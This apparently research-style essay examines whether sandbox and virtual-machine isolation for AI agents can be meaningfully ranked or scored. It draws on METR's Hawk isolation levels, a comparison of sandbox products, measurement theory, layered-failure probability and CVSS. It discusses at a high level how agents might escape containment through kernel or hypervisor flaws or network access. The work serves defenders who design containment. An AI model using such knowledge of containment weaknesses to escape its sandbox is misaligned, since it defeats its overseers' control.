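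That conclusion depends on how finely one divides up the routes. Rowe and colleagues treat an attack as the failure of a security goal, whatever events cause it. On that description, both environments have the same single route, "the agent takes over the host", so they rank as equal, which isn't what the engineers meant either. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, compare attacks on protocols by the assumptions that would rule them out. By that method, the disconnected container is safe if the host's kernel has no flaw that the agent can exploit, and the disconnected virtual machine is safe if the hypervisor has no such flaw. Neither assumption implies the other. Engineers who prefer the virtual machine think the second assumption is more likely to hold.

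It's a reasonable bet. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over 24 months, roughly 300 times as many as in the five isolation programs they studied combined. Published flaws are an imperfect guide, since people find more where they search more. Arguing about which routes are more likely to be open also requires a judgement about difficulty, which the safe comparison does not.

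A ranking also has to account for whether an open interface reaches the host. METR warns that gVisor can look less isolated than an ordinary container from the inside, because some interfaces that the container locks down appear open. gVisor imitates these interfaces, and the imitations never reach the host. A tool that counted open interfaces would wrongly rank gVisor as the weaker of the two, so METR tells evaluators to judge whether an agent reached the host.

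Versions of the same environment can be ranked when they differ by a restriction. Removing a container's network connection or a shared folder takes away possible escape routes without adding any. Adding a protective program is less clear-cut because it is new code that handles the agent's input and may have flaws of its own.

### METR's two levels

METR runs its evaluations on software called Hawk, which offers two isolation levels, "strict" and "standard". Under strict, containers run with reduced privileges, a hardened runtime such as gVisor or a microVM separates them from the host's kernel, and the agent can reach only what the person launching the evaluation allows. Under standard, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task definition specifies what it can reach. Neither level allows internet access by default.

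With default settings, strict is the stronger level on nearly any view. The settings can change that.

| Configuration | Boundary between agent and host kernel | Privileges in the container | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, default | Yes | Reduced | None |
| Strict, with a GPU | None for the part that uses the GPU | Reduced | None |
| Strict, all domains allowed | Yes | Reduced | All of it |
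| Standard, default | None | Ordinary | None |
| Standard, with Kata | Yes, a microVM | Ordinary | None unless the task asks |

None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can pass a GPU through to the sandbox, so a strict task that needs one runs that part in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. METR advises users who run untrusted code this way to compensate with measures such as no internet access, closer monitoring or dedicated machines. A standard task that names the Kata runtime gets its own kernel but keeps its ordinary privileges and network settings. A "standard" environment can therefore have the kernel boundary that a "strict" one lacks, while the strict one has tighter privileges, so neither can be ranked above the other. Comparing a strict environment that allows every domain with a default standard one is similar to the earlier comparison of the virtual machine and the container.

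Within one evaluation, Hawk lets a single task raise the isolation level but never lower it. This rule assumes that the levels are ordered, and any two labels can be put in order. But the rule doesn't ensure that a task's environment is at least as strong as those of the other tasks. In METR's own example, one task in a set of strict tasks is given access to the whole internet. Hawk accepts this because the task's level is still strict, although the agent has routes out that are closed in the other tasks. A task's isolation settings also replace most of those chosen for the whole set, so a task whose settings don't repeat an extra restriction loses it and is still labelled strict.

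The rule makes more sense as a rule about control. At strict, the person launching the evaluation decides what the sandbox may reach, and at standard the task's author does. Preventing a task from dropping to standard keeps its author from taking over that decision. This is useful, particularly for tasks written by other people, but it ranks the levels by who decides, not by how well the environment contains an agent.

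Even the lists of permitted sites give only a partial order. One sandbox may allow access to a package index and another to a code-hosting site, with neither list containing the other. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean stronger containment, because, as METR notes, an agent can still send data to a host it is allowed to reach.

### Five products on several measures

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products in May 2026, on one machine with default settings. They treated untrusted code, such as an AI agent's, running on the operator's own infrastructure as the adversary. Four of their six measures appear below. The first is how many kernel functions the code could still reach, out of 14 linked to past attacks. The second is how many details about the host leaked into the sandbox, and the third is how many standard Linux protections an operator cannot add. The fourth is whether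 the product keeps its isolation software up to date. Lower numbers are better.

| Product | Technology | Risky functions reachable | Host details leaked | Protections unavailable | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, self-hosted | microVM | 7 | 0 | 0 | Frozen |
| arrakis | microVM | 12 | 1 | 0 | Frozen |
| microsandbox | microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | Current |
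| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 5 | Current |

If one product counts as stronger than another only when it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one, four of the ten pairs can be ranked. E2B and microsandbox are both stronger than arrakis, and microsandbox and gVisor are both stronger than Daytona. In the other six pairs, each product is better in at least one column. For example, E2B exposes fewer risky functions than microsandbox, but it ran a version of its isolation software that had not changed for 399 days.

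Andronchik and Lokhmakov also recorded a fifth measure, how much public *fuzzing* each product's isolation software receives. Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to find its bugs. gVisor gets the most, the software beneath arrakis and Daytona gets some, and the software beneath E2B and microsandbox gets none that is publicly visible. Adding this measure reduces the number of comparable pairs to one out of ten, gVisor over Daytona.

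Knowing an environment's isolation technology is not enough to rank it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microVMs, user-space kernels and containers form fairly distinct classes by architecture, but that products within a class behave differently. Daytona, the container product, receives security fixes promptly, while two of the three microVM products lag by more than a year. These measures are all proxies, and none lists the ways an agent could escape. Even so, they give little support for a single ranking, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine them into an overall score.

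### When majorities run in a circle

"Stronger" could instead mean "holds against more kinds of agent". If each test has a yes-or-no result, environments can always be ranked, with ties, by counting how many kinds of agent fail to leave each one.

But results usually come in degrees. An agent may need an hour to get out of one environment and a week to get out of another. Suppose three agents with different skills each try to leave three environments, and a tester records how many hours each agent takes to get out of each one. The figures are invented.

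| | Environment X | Environment Y | Environment Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| Agent Q | 2 | 50 | 9 |
| Agent R | 8 | 5 | 30 |

Environment X holds agents P and R longer than Y does, so X beats Y by two agents to one. Y holds P and Q longer than Z does, so Y beats Z by the same margin. But Z holds Q and R longer than X does, so Z also beats X by two to one. These results form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the environments can represent all three.

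Better measurement wouldn't remove the circle, because hours are already on a ratio scale and the example assumes that the tester recorded them without error. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same circle in the eighteenth century, in elections with three candidates.

A tester can always avoid a circular ranking by changing the rule. Ranking by average holding time puts Y first at 22.3 hours, followed by X at 16.7 and Z at 14. This suits an operator who expects the three agents equally often, but one who mostly runs P should choose X. A threshold of at least 10 hours for holding an agent also puts Y first, with X and Z tied, while a threshold of 6 hours ties all three. The ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of agents or the threshold, and an isolation rating alone doesn't include either.

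The ranking of two encryption schemes can depend on the attacker. Cryptographers rate encryption in bits, where each extra bit doubles the resources needed for the most efficient known attack. The US standards institute NIST places ML-KEM-768, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, in the same security category as an older cipher, AES-192. In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) find that ML-KEM-768 is 6 bits weaker than AES-192 if only computing time counts, but 126 bits stronger if memory counts as much as time. The order reverses once memory is weighted about 4.5% as heavily as time.

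Gupta and Rana use reversals like this to prove that no rating can be faithful to the attack costs, cover every pair of schemes, and be independent of how those costs are calculated. They acknowledge that the mathematics is old and elementary. The same argument applies to agent environments, with kinds of agent in place of costing methods. If one agent finds environment X harder to leave and another finds Y harder, any single ranking of X and Y will be wrong for at least one of the agents.

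### A test for a single ranking

In practice, different agents might rank environments in much the same order. A more capable agent could be better at everything, in which case one ranking would work for all agents. This can be tested with a method that Louis Guttman (not the Joshua Guttman of the protocol paper) developed for social science questionnaires in the 1940s. For example, people who would accept an immigrant as a next-door neighbour would presumably also accept one in their town and in their country. If everybody's answers nest like this, the questions form a *Guttman scale*, and you can reconstruct all of a person's answers from the number of times they said yes.

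To apply the test, an evaluator gives every agent the same number of attempts at every environment and lists the environments each agent leaves. The lists are nested if, for any two agents, one list contains the other. In that case, a single ranking fits every agent. The environment that the fewest agents can leave goes at the top, and any agent that can leave one environment can also leave every environment ranked below it.

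Suppose one agent can leave environment X but not Y, and another can leave Y but not X. Y is stronger against the first agent and X is stronger against the second, so no single ranking fits both results. Counting how many agents can leave each environment would still produce a ranking, but it would contradict the results of at least one of these agents.

The test is useful because labels that only look orderly are unlikely to pass it by luck, provided that the agents' results vary enough. With four environments, an agent could in principle produce 16 different lists, from none of them to all of them, but a Guttman scale allows only 5. With seven environments, it allows 8 of 128.

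It can also rank some environments that can't be ranked by their routes out. The route out of the disconnected virtual machine is through the hypervisor, while the route out of the disconnected container is through the kernel. But if every agent that can break the hypervisor can also break the kernel, and some can break only the kernel, then the virtual machine is stronger, because it contains every agent the container does and some that the container doesn't. This is probably what engineers mean when they call virtual machines stronger. Tests could refute the claim by finding a single agent that knows of a hypervisor flaw but no kernel flaw.

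Real results would fit the nested pattern less neatly. Researchers usually report the share of results that the best nested pattern reproduces. If ten agents each tried six environments and three of the 60 results broke the pattern, the share would be 0.95. The share can be high even when the results don't help rank the environments. If no agent ever escapes, for example, every list is empty and the pattern fits perfectly. Chance also affects the results, because an agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts may look incapable after 20. The Rasch model, described earlier for students and test questions, allows for this by using probabilities.

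Even a good fit applies only to the agents and environments tested. Environments that differ only in their host boundary seem likely to be roughly nested. Nesting seems much less likely when networks and credentials also differ, because finding kernel flaws and persuading strangers online are such different skills. Rashidi found that researchers rarely test isolation designs side by side, so these predictions are mostly speculation for now.

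### Fixing the conditions

Environments can be ranked completely if the question is narrowed to one agent, one configuration of each environment and one thing to protect. Each environment's result can then be a single number, such as the median time until escape, and the environments can be ordered by that number. In the invented example, they rank X, Y, Z against P alone, Y, Z, X against Q, and Z, X, Y against R. Rowe and colleagues narrow the question in the same way for protocols, comparing them only against a chosen class of attacks and adversaries, though the order may still be partial if the class contains several attacks.

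Specifying the threat model matters most when comparing protections that work differently. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, takes it as established that containers are weaker than microVMs. It does not rank Seatbelt, the rule-based restriction system built into macOS, against either. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's rules. According to the paper, the comparison depends on the threat model and deserves its own study.

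Changing only the protected asset can reverse a ranking. If only the host matters, the virtual machine with open internet access is probably better than the disconnected container. If only strangers' computers matter, the container is clearly better, because an agent would have to take over the host before it could reach anybody. The description also has to include the configuration. With METR's options, for example, a reader can't tell from "strict" alone whether there is a kernel boundary.

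A ranking can be disputed even when it covers only resistance to escape. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider only that criterion, gVisor is the only product that qualifies without caveats. The three microVM products qualify with caveats, and Daytona doesn't qualify. This puts gVisor above the microVMs, whereas the usual ranking puts it below them. The result also depends on thresholds they chose, including no published escape flaws in the previous 24 months.

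Each ranking would apply to only one combination of agent, asset and configuration, so five kinds of agent, four assets and three configurations would require up to 60 rankings of the same products. A ranking would stop applying when a more capable model came out, when somebody found or fixed a flaw, or when a task needed a website that the tested configuration had blocked. A vendor could still advertise a score of 4, but it would be meaningful only if the agent, asset and settings were listed with it.

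The alternative is to keep the generality and accept a partial order, as researchers who study how programs leak secrets do. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) counts one system as at least as secure as another only if it never leaks more, whatever the attacker wants and already believes. A theorem reduces checking every possible attacker to checking whether the leakier system's output could be processed further to produce the safer system's output. Gupta and Rana similarly sort pairs of encryption schemes by whether their order stays the same under every accepted way of measuring the resources an attack requires. *Alternating Product Ciphers* (2013) calls this kind of exchange "lucrative" because giving up some comparisons makes the remaining ones more meaningful.

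A published partial order of agent environments would list the comparisons that hold for every agent under consideration and what the other comparisons depend on. It would show, for example, that giving a strict Hawk task access to the whole internet weakens containment. But a team choosing between strict with a GPU and standard with Kata would first have to decide which escape routes worried it more.

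## Can ratings of separate protections be added up?

If neither of two environments scores higher on every protection, a team might average each environment's scores and choose the one with the higher average. Suppose environment X scores 1 for its host boundary and 4 for its network controls, while environment Y scores 2 for both. X has the higher average, 2.5 to 2, despite its weaker host boundary.

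If the scores show only the order of the four levels, the team could just as well have numbered them 1, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. X would still average 2.5, but Y would average 3.5 and rank above X. The table also compares the environments by their lowest and highest scores. Its last column adds 10 to every host score and leaves the network scores unchanged.

| | Original scores | Levels renumbered 1, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | 10 added to host scores only |
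|---|---|---|---|
| X (host, network) | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 11, 4 |
| Y (host, network) | 2, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 12, 2 |
| Higher mean | X | Y | X |
| Higher minimum | Y | Y | X |
| Higher maximum | X | X | Y |

The first renumbering doesn't change comparisons by minimum or maximum score, because it applies to both scales and keeps all the scores in order. The second does, because it changes how host scores compare with network scores. The second renumbering is fair unless someone has established that, for example, a level-2 host boundary is harder to get past than a level-1 network control. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* defines its levels in the same words for every layer, but an agent might still find one kernel-enforced limit much easier to defeat than another.

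### What ordinal scores allow

Mathematicians have worked out exactly which ways of combining scores survive renumbering. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the results. Write x and y for two environments' lists of scores, and F for a rule that turns a list into one number. The rule passes their test if, for every renumbering φ that preserves order,

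F(x) ≤ F(y) exactly when F(φ(x)) ≤ F(φ(y)).

The general theorems cover any interval of scores, but the results are simplest for an open interval, which has no lowest or highest score that every renumbering must leave in place. Suppose the interval is open, raising a score never lowers the result, and a list of identical scores gives that same score. If all the protections share one ordinal scale, the rules that pass are exactly those built from the scores using only minimum and maximum, such as the median of three scores, which is the largest of the three pairwise minimums. If each protection has its own independent scale, the only rules that pass return the score of one chosen protection and ignore the rest. Dropping the condition about identical scores only allows the team to relabel the result without changing the order, or to give every environment the same result.

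Suppose a rule combines a host score of 1 and a network score of 4 into 2.5, on the same scale as the inputs. Some renumbering leaves 1 and 4 in place and moves 2.5 to 3. The rule still returns 2.5 because its inputs haven't changed, but the result should now be 3. The rule must therefore return one of its two inputs. If it returns the host score for one pair in which the host score is lower, it must do so for every such pair, because a renumbering can turn any of them into any other. The same holds if it returns the network score, and for pairs in which the network score is lower. The only possible rules are therefore to return the host score, the network score, the minimum or the maximum. If the team may renumber the two scales separately, it can also turn a pair with a lower host score into one with a lower network score. The rule must then always return the host score or always return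 the network score.

The common-scale result for continuous rules doesn't require the levels to be numbers. Marichal and Mesiar credit Sergei Ovchinnikov with an earlier and more general proof. It covers any ordered set in which an order-preserving rearrangement can carry any increasing pair to any other.

A fixed list of four levels isn't such a set, because any rearrangement changes the order. The team could therefore get around the theorems by writing a lookup table with an overall level for each of the 16 combinations of host and network scores. There are about 4.3 billion such tables, and whoever fills one in still has to decide whether 1 and 4 together are better than 2 and 2, which the separate scores don't determine. A scale with a true bottom also allows slightly more rules than an open interval does. If 0 always means "no protection", a rule may return 0 whenever the network scores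 0 and the host score otherwise.

Even on a common scale, the team has to choose between the minimum, which favours Y, and the maximum, which favours X. The right choice depends on how the protections are arranged. If the host boundary and the network controls block separate routes to the same harm, an agent can try both, so the weaker one matters more. If two layers block the same route, one behind the other, the agent has to defeat both, so the pair is at least as strong as its stronger layer, provided neither layer introduces new flaws. Both rules are crude; for example, raising Y's network score from 2 to 4 leaves its minimum at 2, although the change may block most of what an agent could do online.

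### Ranking combinations to justify addition

Adding up ratings requires better evidence than a separate ranking of each protection, but it doesn't require a way to join sandboxes end to end, as rods are joined to add their lengths. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory of *conjoint measurement*, which starts from a ranking of combinations. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result four years earlier. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) describes momentum, for example, as a conjoint structure of mass and velocity. Momentum is mass times velocity, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of mass and velocity.

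For agent environments, the team would rank whole configurations (h, n), where h is the host level and n the network level. It would then look for two sets of numbers, u for host levels and v for network levels, such that

(h, n) ≿ (h′, n′) exactly when u(h) + v(n) ≥ u(h′) + v(n′).

If tests found Y stronger than X, then u(2) + v(2) would have to exceed u(1) + v(4), so raising the host level from 1 to 2 would add more strength than raising the network level from 2 to 4. The team learns the sizes of the steps from the comparisons instead of assuming them when it numbers the levels.

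Numbers of this kind exist only if the ranking meets certain conditions, and tests can show that it doesn't. One is *single cancellation*. If a virtual machine is stronger than a container with one set of network controls, it must be stronger with every other set too. Another is *double cancellation*, which concerns trade-offs. Suppose that

- host 1 with network 1 is at least as strong as host 0 with network 2, and
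- host 2 with network 2 is at least as strong as host 1 with network 4.

In an additive scheme, the host step from 0 to 1 is then worth at least as much as the network step from 1 to 2, and the host step from 1 to 2 is worth at least as much as the network step from 2 to 4. The full host step from 0 to 2 must therefore be worth at least as much as the full network step from 1 to 4, so host 2 with network 1 must be at least as strong as host 0 with network 4. If tests show the opposite, no choice of u and v can represent the results.

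Luce and Tukey also needed technical conditions to guarantee enough levels for fine comparisons. When all the conditions hold, the team can change u and v only by multiplying both by the same positive constant and adding a separate constant to each. These changes don't affect which configuration has the higher total. Both scales are then interval scales with a common unit, so it is meaningful to say that a particular host upgrade adds as much as a particular network upgrade.

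Two protections with five levels each give 25 configurations and 100 double-cancellation checks that single cancellation doesn't already guarantee. A ranking is unlikely to pass them all by luck. Seven protections with five levels each give 78,125 configurations, which is too many to rank in full, although a sample could expose serious failures. A few violations could be due to chance.

Some failures of adding up ratings can be predicted without any tests. Suppose the aim is to protect strangers' computers. If the agent has an open internet connection, replacing its container with a virtual machine makes no difference, because the agent can already reach those computers. If it has no connection, the replacement helps, because the agent has to take over the host before it can reach them. The value of one protection therefore depends on the setting of the other, but an additive scheme gives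 the replacement the same value in both cases, whatever weights it uses.

### Points for time, skill and equipment

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, has an established method for rating the difficulty of an attack, called its *attack potential*. Evaluators score what the attacker would need on several factors and add up the points. EURO-MILS, a European project on secure virtualisation, lists five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (roughly, access to it) and equipment.

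Addition is more promising here than for protections of different kinds, because each factor describes something the attacker has to supply. Single cancellation is plausible, since needing six months instead of a week makes an attack harder whoever carries it out. The trade-offs are more doubtful, because adding points implies that moving from a layman to a team of experts counts for the same amount whether the attack takes a week or six months. Six months of the team's time costs far more than a week of it. Adding points could still work if they were logarithmic, with each point multiplying the effort, but an attack with 20 points would then be much more than twice as hard as one with 10.

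The choice of points can also determine which attack ranks as harder. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compares the general table with the one for smartcards. The smartcard table gives an attack one score for identifying it and another for exploiting it. Evaluators add the two scores, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024).

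| Factor | General table | Smartcards, identification | Smartcards, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 to 19 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

In a hypothetical slow attack, a layman needs more than six months for each phase. In a fast one, several experts need less than a day for each. Both attacks use only public knowledge, and their access and equipment are the same. For time, expertise and knowledge, the general table gives the slow attack 19 points and the fast one 1 + 8 = 9. The smartcard table gives the slow attack 6 + 10 = 16 and the fast one 1 + 7 + 3 + 6 = 17, so the fast attack now ranks as harder.

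Both tables may be right, since time and expertise could trade off differently for a bank card and for a server. EURO-MILS likewise proposes values specific to its own kind of system. Anyone scoring escapes by AI agents therefore needs evidence about how these factors trade off for agents, which can run without breaks and in many copies at once. GlobalPlatform also notes that multi-part attacks are "not really considered", and an agent may well need to exploit several flaws in sequence to escape.

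### Crude sums that predict well

These conditions may seem too demanding, because crude sums often work. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected cases in which people predicted an outcome from several scores, and compared their predictions with weighted sums of the same scores. In the table, a value of 1 would be a perfect correlation with the outcome. The random weights always had the right sign but had random sizes. Researchers chose the fitted weights to suit one set of cases and then tested them on others.

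| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois psychology students' grades, predicted by fellow students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon graduate students' later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equally weighted sums predicted better than the judges in every case, and better than sums with fitted weights in two of the three. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. The sums predicted well even though nobody had shown that an exam score and a grade average satisfy double cancellation. A vendor could fairly argue that a sum of isolation scores might also predict well.

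However, the sums worked because Dawes required each score to point in the same direction whatever the values of the others. He traced this condition, which is close to single cancellation, to *Foundations of Measurement*. When it holds and the scores don't tend to move in opposite directions, different sets of weights give similar rankings. For two uncorrelated scores a and b on comparable scales, the sums a + 2b and 2a + b have a correlation of 0.8. If a and b have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the sums drops to 0.5, and at −0.8 it is zero. So the weights matter a lot if vendors with strong host boundaries tend to leave the network open, which is why X and Y are awkward to compare.

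Dawes also insisted on standardising the scores before adding them, so that a typical difference counts the same on each scale. The totals then depend on which other products are in the sample. X is one level behind Y on the host boundary and two levels ahead on the network. After standardising, Y has the higher total whenever all the products' network scores are more than twice as spread out as their host scores. Adding a few products with unusual networks could therefore reverse the ranking of X and Y, even though neither has changed.

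Sometimes the weights don't matter much. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose new handgun ammunition in the 1970s. Ballistics experts rated the bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and the bullet selected using an equally weighted sum was better than the existing one on all three. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet in both stopping power and danger, so any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight. Similarly, on the four measures in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of sandboxes, any sum with positive weights would put E2B, microsandbox or gVisor first, because they are the only three that no other product outranks.

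Anyone defending a total isolation score on Dawes's grounds would need to compare it with outcomes. They would first score a collection of environments, then give the same agents the same time in each and record how often and how quickly the agents escaped. Some agents would have to escape, or there would be no differences for the total to predict. The test should include agents and environments that weren't used to choose the weights. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per score before they reliably beat equal ones. For seven protections, that means 105 to 140 environments, but the taxonomy's first version covers only 26 products. Equal weights would be the better choice at that size, though someone would still have to check whether they predict escapes.

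Dawes thought a simple sum could be worth using even when the outcome can't be measured, as when a university selects students for their success decades later. That is a decent argument for preferring a sum of isolation scores to somebody's overall impression. It is weaker when there is an adversary, and none of Dawes's examples had one. An agent trying to get out will look for the weakest protection, so a strong score elsewhere may not compensate for it. Even if totals correlated moderately with containment strength across many environments, a few dangerous environments could still have high totals, and an agent would exploit those.

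### When two layers share a weakness

Addition seems to work better for stacked layers. Suppose an agent must get past two layers to escape and has a 0.01 chance of getting past each. If the failures are independent, its chance of escaping is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If we score protections by how many factors of ten they reduce the chance of escape, each layer scores 2 and the pair scores 4, which is exactly the sum.

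Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a flaw in a kernel that both rely on. The shared cause contributes 0.001. The remaining failures have a probability of 0.009 for each layer and are independent, so they contribute 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The chance of escape is then

0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

about eleven times the figure for independent layers. The second layer still makes escape about nine times less likely than one layer would, but the pair's score is about 3, not 4. A third layer with the same shared weakness would add almost nothing, because the chance of escape could not fall below 0.001.

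Layers don't need a common flaw to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this with two intrusion detection systems, programs that watch for attacks. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that system A misses attack x, and θ_B(x) the chance that B misses it. Even if the two systems fail independently on any particular attack, the chance that both miss the next attack is

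Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates. The *covariance*, the last term, is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

The same formula applies to agents trying to get past two layers. Suppose one agent in ten is capable enough to have a 0.1 chance of getting past each layer, while the others have no chance. Each layer then fails 0.01 of the time on average, as before. A capable agent gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the overall chance of escape is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. That is ten times the product of the averages, even though the layers share no flaw. If instead one tenth of agents can defeat only the first layer and a different tenth only the second, no agent escapes.

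Two pairs of layers can therefore have the same individual scores but very different joint strength. If each layer has an average failure rate of 0.01, the rate at which both fail together could be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. No formula can calculate that joint rate from the two separate rates alone, even though probabilities are much better suited to arithmetic than levels 0 to 4. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two systems ranked best individually may not make the best pair.

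They call claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", and the best-known evidence comes from ordinary software faults. Engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence decision, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

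The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest gave correct results on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application, and said their result didn't make multiple versions useless.

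AI coding agents produce similar results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

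These figures can't be carried over to sandbox layers, because they come from random inputs, whereas attackers search for faults. Deliberate attack could make shared weaknesses more damaging, because an agent that finds one can keep using it. On the other hand, a container and a hypervisor may share fewer weaknesses than the students' programs did, because they do different jobs and the students were all solving the same problem. Some security engineers object that probabilities don't suit deliberate attacks at all. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know who will attack, or how, and that this uncertainty is enough to make probabilities useful.

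They recommend choosing each layer to be strong where the others are weak. This can also limit how often both layers fail, even if their failures aren't independent. Suppose half of all escape attempts target the kernel and half target credentials. Layer A fails against 0.1% of kernel attempts and 2% of credential attempts, and layer B has the reverse rates. Each layer alone fails against 1.05% of attempts. Attempts of either kind can't defeat both layers more often than they defeat the stronger one, so the pair fails at most 0.1% of the time. Two copies of layer A could fail together up to 1.05% of the time, although any scheme that adds the layers' average scores would give both pairs the same total.

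Using this bound requires recording failures separately for each kind of attack, so a single score per layer is not enough. Anyone claiming more than the bound allows has to test the layers together, which takes many more attempts as failures become rarer. A few hundred attempts give a rough estimate of a 0.01 failure rate, but a pair of layers that fails 0.0001 of the time would let an agent through only about once in 10,000 attempts. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the much lower failure rates life-critical software requires.

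## How well has CVSS, the most used security score, held up?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines unlike properties of a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, into one severity score from 0 to 10. A US advisory council presented the first version in 2004, and FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for the flaws it lists, and many companies use them to decide what to fix first. CVSS rates flaws rather than environments, but it has the same problems that a total isolation score would have. Researchers have also tested it far more than isolation ratings, comparing it with expert judgement, repeat ratings and real attacks.

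### How version 3.1 calculates a score

An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, choosing each answer from a short, ordered list. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns a number to nearly every answer.

| Question | Answers and their numbers |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? (attack vector) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
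| Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? (attack complexity) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What privileges must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Must another person do something? (user interaction) | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Do the effects cross a security boundary? (Scope) | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost? (three questions) | For each: high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

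Confidentiality is about who can read data, integrity about whether data can be trusted, and availability about whether the system keeps working. If the effects stay within the boundary, CVSS calculates the score in three steps.

Loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

Score = 6.42 × loss + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

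If the effects cross a boundary, low and high privileges count as 0.68 and 0.5 instead. The impact term becomes 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵, and the analyst multiplies the final sum by 1.08. No score can go above 10.

For example, an attacker might exploit a generic flaw from an ordinary account on the machine. The attack is simple, requires no action from anyone else, and causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

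| Step | Effects stay inside | Effects cross a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.01 |
| Loss | 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Sum | 7.71 | 8.06, times 1.08 = 8.70 |
| Score | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Both scores fall in the band that FIRST labels "high", from 7.0 to 8.9. "Critical" starts at 9.0.

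The eight questions allow 2,592 sets of answers but at most 101 scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. The actual number is lower, because the mildest flaw that does any harm gets 1.6. Aitel (2019) titled a mailing-list post *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. The local flaw above scores 8.8 if it lets code out of its sandbox. A flaw that causes the same losses without crossing a boundary also scores 8.8 if an attacker can exploit it over the network once a user opens a file. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether the flaw permits an escape, though FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the eight answers too.

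### CVSS and sandbox escapes

Version 3 dealt with escapes through the Scope question. FIRST uses "security authority" to mean anything that controls which programs and users may access which resources, and its examples include an operating system and a sandbox environment. Scope is "changed" when a flaw in something under one authority lets an attacker affect something under another. If an agent exploits a flaw to take over a program inside its virtual machine, Scope is unchanged, unless the flaw also lets the agent delete the host's files.

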